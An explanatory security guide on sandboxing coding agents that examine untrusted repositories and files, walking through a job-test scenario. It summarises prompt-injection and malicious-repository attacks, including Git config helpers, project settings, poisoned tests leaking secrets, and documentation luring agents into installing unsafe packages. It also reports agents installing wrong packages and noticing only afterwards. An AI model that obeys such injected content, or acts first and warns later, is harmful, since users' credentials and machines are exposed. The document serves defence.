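Code can run before the model reads any files. When a coding agent starts in a folder, the harness usually runs Git to find the current branch and recent changes. A repository's own Git configuration can name a helper program for Git to run. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, reports that the company Manifold Security found eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents. The helper ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had said whether to trust the folder.

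The danger of inspecting a Git project depends on how it arrived. According to the Git manual, cloning doesn't copy a repository's configuration or hooks, so it is generally safe to clone a stranger's repository and read its history. A zip file or shared folder, however, can contain the original `.git` folder, including settings that the stranger chose. Git normally refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user account, but this check doesn't help with unpacked files, because they belong to the person who unpacks them. The manual recommends making a clean copy with `git clone --no-local`, which still carries some risk and is best done inside a sandbox.

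A clean clone still contains the project's ordinary files, which can include settings for agents and editors. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that once a user had trusted a project, these settings could make Codex start an add-on server from the repository and make Claude Code use a program from the repository in place of Git. Neither attack needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises developers to "treat trusting a project like running its setup script". The company sells a product that monitors coding agents, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

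Attackers already use project settings this way. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm, Miasma, that put a launch command in seven configuration files, for tools including Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code. Datadog cites another campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects.

An editor with a mode for untrusted folders can be a safer place for a first look at unknown code. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* explains that the editor's Restricted Mode blocks the terminal by default. An agent running in a separate terminal doesn't get this protection.

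An agent can run a project's code while trying to understand it. If a user asks how many records a data file contains, the agent may write a short script to load the file. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can make the loader call any function the file's author chose, so loading the file to count its records can run an attack.

| Activity | What may run | How to look without running it |
|---|---|---|
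| Installing a package | Install scripts and build code from the package | Download it without installing it, then read the files |
| Building a project | Commands in the build files | Read the build files |
| Running tests | The tests, their setup files and the project itself | Read the tests and setup files |
| Opening a notebook | The code in its cells, once somebody runs them | Read the notebook file as text |
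| Opening an office document | Macros, if the office program allows them | Extract the text with a tool that can't run macros |
| Loading a saved object, such as a pickle file | Any code that the file tells the loader to call | Ask for a data-only format, such as JSON |

Importing a Python module runs code, even if the agent only wants to list the module's functions. *LivePI* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, includes a package whose hidden code runs on import. A filter that looks for injected instructions doesn't catch this attack, because the attack is in the code and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Even a security scan can run code. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that its scanner may start a project's package manager, which could run malicious code if the project's configuration is hostile.

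Installing packages with npm, the main JavaScript package manager, has become safer. GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that npm version 12 no longer runs install scripts from dependencies (the packages a project relies on) unless the user allows them. This helps when Ana adds a package to her own project, but it helps less when she doubts the project itself. Robert points out in a blog post that the project's own scripts still run. npm also keeps the list of permitted scripts in the project's `package.json` file, so a hostile author could fill it in beforehand.

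Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how much the danger depends on the task. They hid code that steals a secret in copies of 20 real repositories, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. Across 1,920 runs, the secret leaked in:

- 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests
- 24.9% when it was to install and build the project
- 14.8% when it was to add a feature
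- 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

The agents could act without approval, and every repository contained an attack, so the percentages aren't estimates of everyday risk. GPT-5.4 has also had several successors. The ranking of the tasks is more useful. An agent told to run the tests usually has to run the poisoned test file, while an agent fixing a bug may never run it.

### Files that attack the program that opens them

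A parser is a program that turns a file's bytes into something structured, such as a picture or a list of folders. If the parser has a memory flaw, a crafted file may let an attacker take control of it, even though nobody meant to execute the file.

Under Chromium's policy *The Rule Of 2*, code in the Chrome browser should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, a language without memory safety (such as C or C++), and high privilege. Chromium counts a process as highly privileged if it runs under a person's account, as an unconfined agent and its tools do. When Ana's agent opens a stranger's image, two of the three conditions already hold, so the image library must be memory-safe or run in a sandbox. Few users know what language their image library is written in, so the sandbox is the practical choice.

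Chromium also recommends converting complicated files into simpler ones. The PNG image format is complicated, and the C software that handles it has had memory flaws. A sandboxed process can turn a PNG into a plain grid of pixels, so that a more privileged program has to read only the grid. Ana can do the same with a stranger's PDF by extracting its text in a sandbox without network access and giving her agent only the text. She would lose the layout and any attachments, which may matter for some tasks.

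Archives can do harm even if the unpacking program has no memory flaw. An entry's name may contain `..`, or a link may lead to another folder, and a program that doesn't check for these can write outside the destination. A small archive can also expand until it fills the disk. A sandbox that can write only to an empty folder with a size limit confines the damage in both cases.

The sandbox has to cover the parser that opens the file. If the harness decodes an image, a sandbox around shell commands doesn't protect the harness. If the harness sends the unopened file to the model provider, the provider's servers do the parsing.

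Git also handles complicated input, and cloning hasn't always been safe. GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced* advised users to upgrade to version 2.30.2 or, if they couldn't do so immediately, to take precautions such as not cloning untrusted repositories.

An attack on a parser needs a flaw in the software that opens the file, whereas a malicious install script only needs somebody to run it. For most users, keeping software up to date and not running unknown code will probably prevent more harm than opening every image in isolation.

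### Text that misleads the agent

Plain text doesn't run and needs almost no parsing, but it can still carry a prompt injection, so the agent that reads it should have as little access as possible. To summarize a stranger's document, an agent needs only the document and a connection to its model. The user can turn off the web, mail and file-writing tools, and should also turn off long-term memory, because Podala Narasimha warns that injected text saved there can influence later sessions. The worst result is then a false summary. This can still do harm, for example if the summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause, so the user should check the important points against the original.

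Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, compares Chromium's rule with the lethal trifecta. Both warn against combining three risky conditions.

### Minimum isolation for six tasks

The table gives a minimum for each task. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from the four questions, but no source cited here gives it for that task.

| Task | Minimum isolation | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
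| Reading source code from a known author | Read-only access on the user's own computer | Nothing runs, and the main risk is the agent's own mistakes | Inferred |
| Summarizing a stranger's document | Text extraction in a sandboxed process, then an agent with no private data and no tools that act | The file may attack its parser, and its text may mislead the agent | Sandboxed parsing from Chromium; limits on the agent inferred |
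| Unpacking an archive | A sandboxed process with no network, one empty writable folder and a size limit | The archive may attack the unpacking program, write elsewhere or fill the disk | Sandboxed parsing from Chromium; folder and size limits inferred |
| Installing a dependency from a known project | A process sandbox or container without credentials, able to reach only the package registry | Installation may run code, and an attacker may have taken over a trusted package | Inferred |
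| Testing an unknown repository | A disposable virtual machine without credentials, offline during the tests | The tests run a stranger's code, which may attack the kernel | Disposable environment without credentials from Datadog Security Labs; virtual machine and offline tests inferred |
| Running a suspected malicious program | A disposable virtual machine on a separate computer, with no personal data and no route to a home or office network | The program's author probably intends harm and may try to escape | Virtual machine for hostile code from Wang and Zheng, who were discussing shared services; separate computer inferred |

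Sources disagree about whether a container provides enough isolation for an unknown repository. Trail of Bits' *Claude Code in a devcontainer* describes a container that the security company built to audit clients' code and explore untrusted repositories. An older version of Anthropic's *Development containers* recommended such containers only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything inside them, including Claude Code's login details.

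Trail of Bits and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to. Trail of Bits says its container isolates files but is "not complete sandboxing", because its network is open by default. A container with no secrets inside and a closed network would answer Anthropic's objection. But it would still share a kernel with the host or with other containers, so a virtual machine is the better minimum if the repository's author might be hostile.

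### Assessing an unknown repository

Suppose a recruiter Ana has never met sends her a link to a repository and asks her to fix a bug in it as a job test. She wants an agent to tell her whether the project is genuine.

She starts with a disposable environment. Docker Sandboxes lets her create one without sharing a folder from her computer. Docker calls this "mountless", but some connections to the host may remain. SSH agent forwarding, which lets programs in the sandbox use her login keys, is on by default, and the sandbox may share a folder of agent skills with the host. She turns both off. She then tests the sandbox's limits with harmless commands and clones the repository inside it. If the recruiter had sent a zip file, she would unpack it there and make a clean clone first. She records the exact commit's identifier because the recruiter could change the project later.

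In the first pass, the agent only reads. Ana starts it in an empty folder next to the repository so the harness doesn't load the project's settings at startup. She allows the tools that read and search files, and turns off the shell, editing and web tools. The network policy permits only the connection to the model provider. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds the login details, so the sandbox doesn't contain them.

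She asks the agent what the project does and what would run if somebody opened, installed or tested it. She also asks for a list of packages with their exact names, versions and sources. If she only wanted to understand the code, she could stop here.

Reading unknown code can reveal an attack but can't rule one out. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration with a repository that contained no malicious code. Researchers had hidden the attack in a DNS record, which normally stores a website's address, and Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error.

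Ana needs to run the tests to reproduce the bug, so she creates a second virtual machine with no agent in it. In the first one, a hostile program could have used the proxy to send requests to the model provider on her account. The second machine has no credentials, no shared folders, and limits on memory and running time. She clones the same commit there, checks the packages against the public registry, and installs them with network access only to that registry. Before running the tests, she blocks all network access, including DNS lookups. If a package has left a program running, that program has no credentials to steal and no way to send data out.

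Ana exports a short plain-text report and leaves the modified project behind. It contains:

- the commit identifier
- a description of the project, and the files that can run automatically
- packages from unusual sources
- the commands she ran and their results
- any connections that the network filter refused.

The agent wrote part of this report after reading a stranger's files, so an injected instruction may have made it describe a hostile project as safe. The filter's log is better evidence, because the filter runs outside the virtual machine and the project can't edit the log. Ana reads the report herself, because another agent with access to her mail might follow any instructions injected into it.

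If the log shows that a test setup file tried to contact an unknown server, Ana has enough reason to decline the job test. If it shows nothing suspicious, she knows only that the project did no visible harm on an empty, offline machine. A malicious program may wait for a certain date or for real credentials, so she should still fix the bug inside a sandbox.

Finally, she deletes both virtual machines rather than just stopping them, because Docker keeps a sandbox's files until the user removes the sandbox. The container from Trail of Bits keeps the command history, Claude Code's settings and any GitHub login even after a rebuild, so a user also has to delete the storage volumes that hold them.

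### Slow work, broken tools and capable models

Isolation takes time, mostly to prepare the environment and download packages again. Starting a microVM usually takes less than a second. A saved template can safely reduce the delay if it contains no credentials and the user makes a fresh copy for each project. Isolation can also save time. For example, Trail of Bits lets Claude Code run commands in its container without asking for approval, which would be reckless on the auditor's own computer.

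Isolation also breaks tools. Trail of Bits warns that network limits stop package managers from working unless the user allows their registries, and Robert expects npm's new default to break projects with native modules. The user can usually allow one registry or install script and keep the other limits. Projects that need a phone, a special graphics card or a company database are harder to isolate, though a test account with invented data is often a good substitute for the database. If a stranger's code works only with real credentials, it is better not to run it.

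Another objection to isolation is that a capable model will notice an attack. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found some support for this in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They wrote project documentation that led agents to install unsafe packages, and tested it on nine combinations of harness and model. In one test, the instructions pointed to an untrusted package server on the local machine. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the problem in all ten runs. It unpacked the package without installing it, found code that would send out secrets, and refused to continue.

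The same model in another harness, Copilot CLI, caught the same attack in only 9 of 30 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a server on the public internet, the result was reversed, with detections in none of the ten Claude Code runs and all ten Copilot CLI runs. A user can't infer from a model's general ability, or from its results in another product, that it will catch an attack.

Agents also noticed problems too late. Bagmar and Saraf tested agents with misspelled and confusing package names, and in 91 runs the agent tried to install the wrong package. In 68 of them, it pointed out the problem only afterwards, when a real attacker's code could already have run. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues gave agents explicit security rules, the agents raised more warnings, but the number of leaks didn't reliably fall.

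Newer models may do better in both tests, but they can't stop the attacks that Heaton and Datadog describe, because the attack code runs before the model reads anything. A capable model is still useful for the first pass, where it may find a problem that Ana would have missed.

### Lighter sandboxes and remote machines

A process sandbox on the user's own computer is reasonable when the user knows the code's author, the kernel is up to date, and the sandbox hides credentials and private files. The user should also have a copy of anything the agent can change. Much everyday work meets these conditions, such as testing a colleague's branch or adding a well-known package. If the task involves add-on servers or an unfamiliar project's settings, the sandbox should contain the whole agent.

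A separate remote machine makes sense for suspected malware, or when the user's computer can't run virtual machines or holds keys to important systems. Anthropic offers cloud sessions for people who want a virtual machine without setting one up. They limit network access by default, so they are a convenient way to examine an unknown public repository. Before using a remote machine to examine suspected malware, the user should check that the provider's terms allow it.

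Remote machines have their own risks. Using one sends confidential code off the user's computer, which a client's contract may forbid. A cloud server may also have permissions in a company's cloud account or a connection to its internal network, so a hostile program could do more damage there than on a laptop. The machine should have no such permissions or connection, and its user should delete it after one project. Podala Narasimha goes further and recommends a new sandbox for each session.
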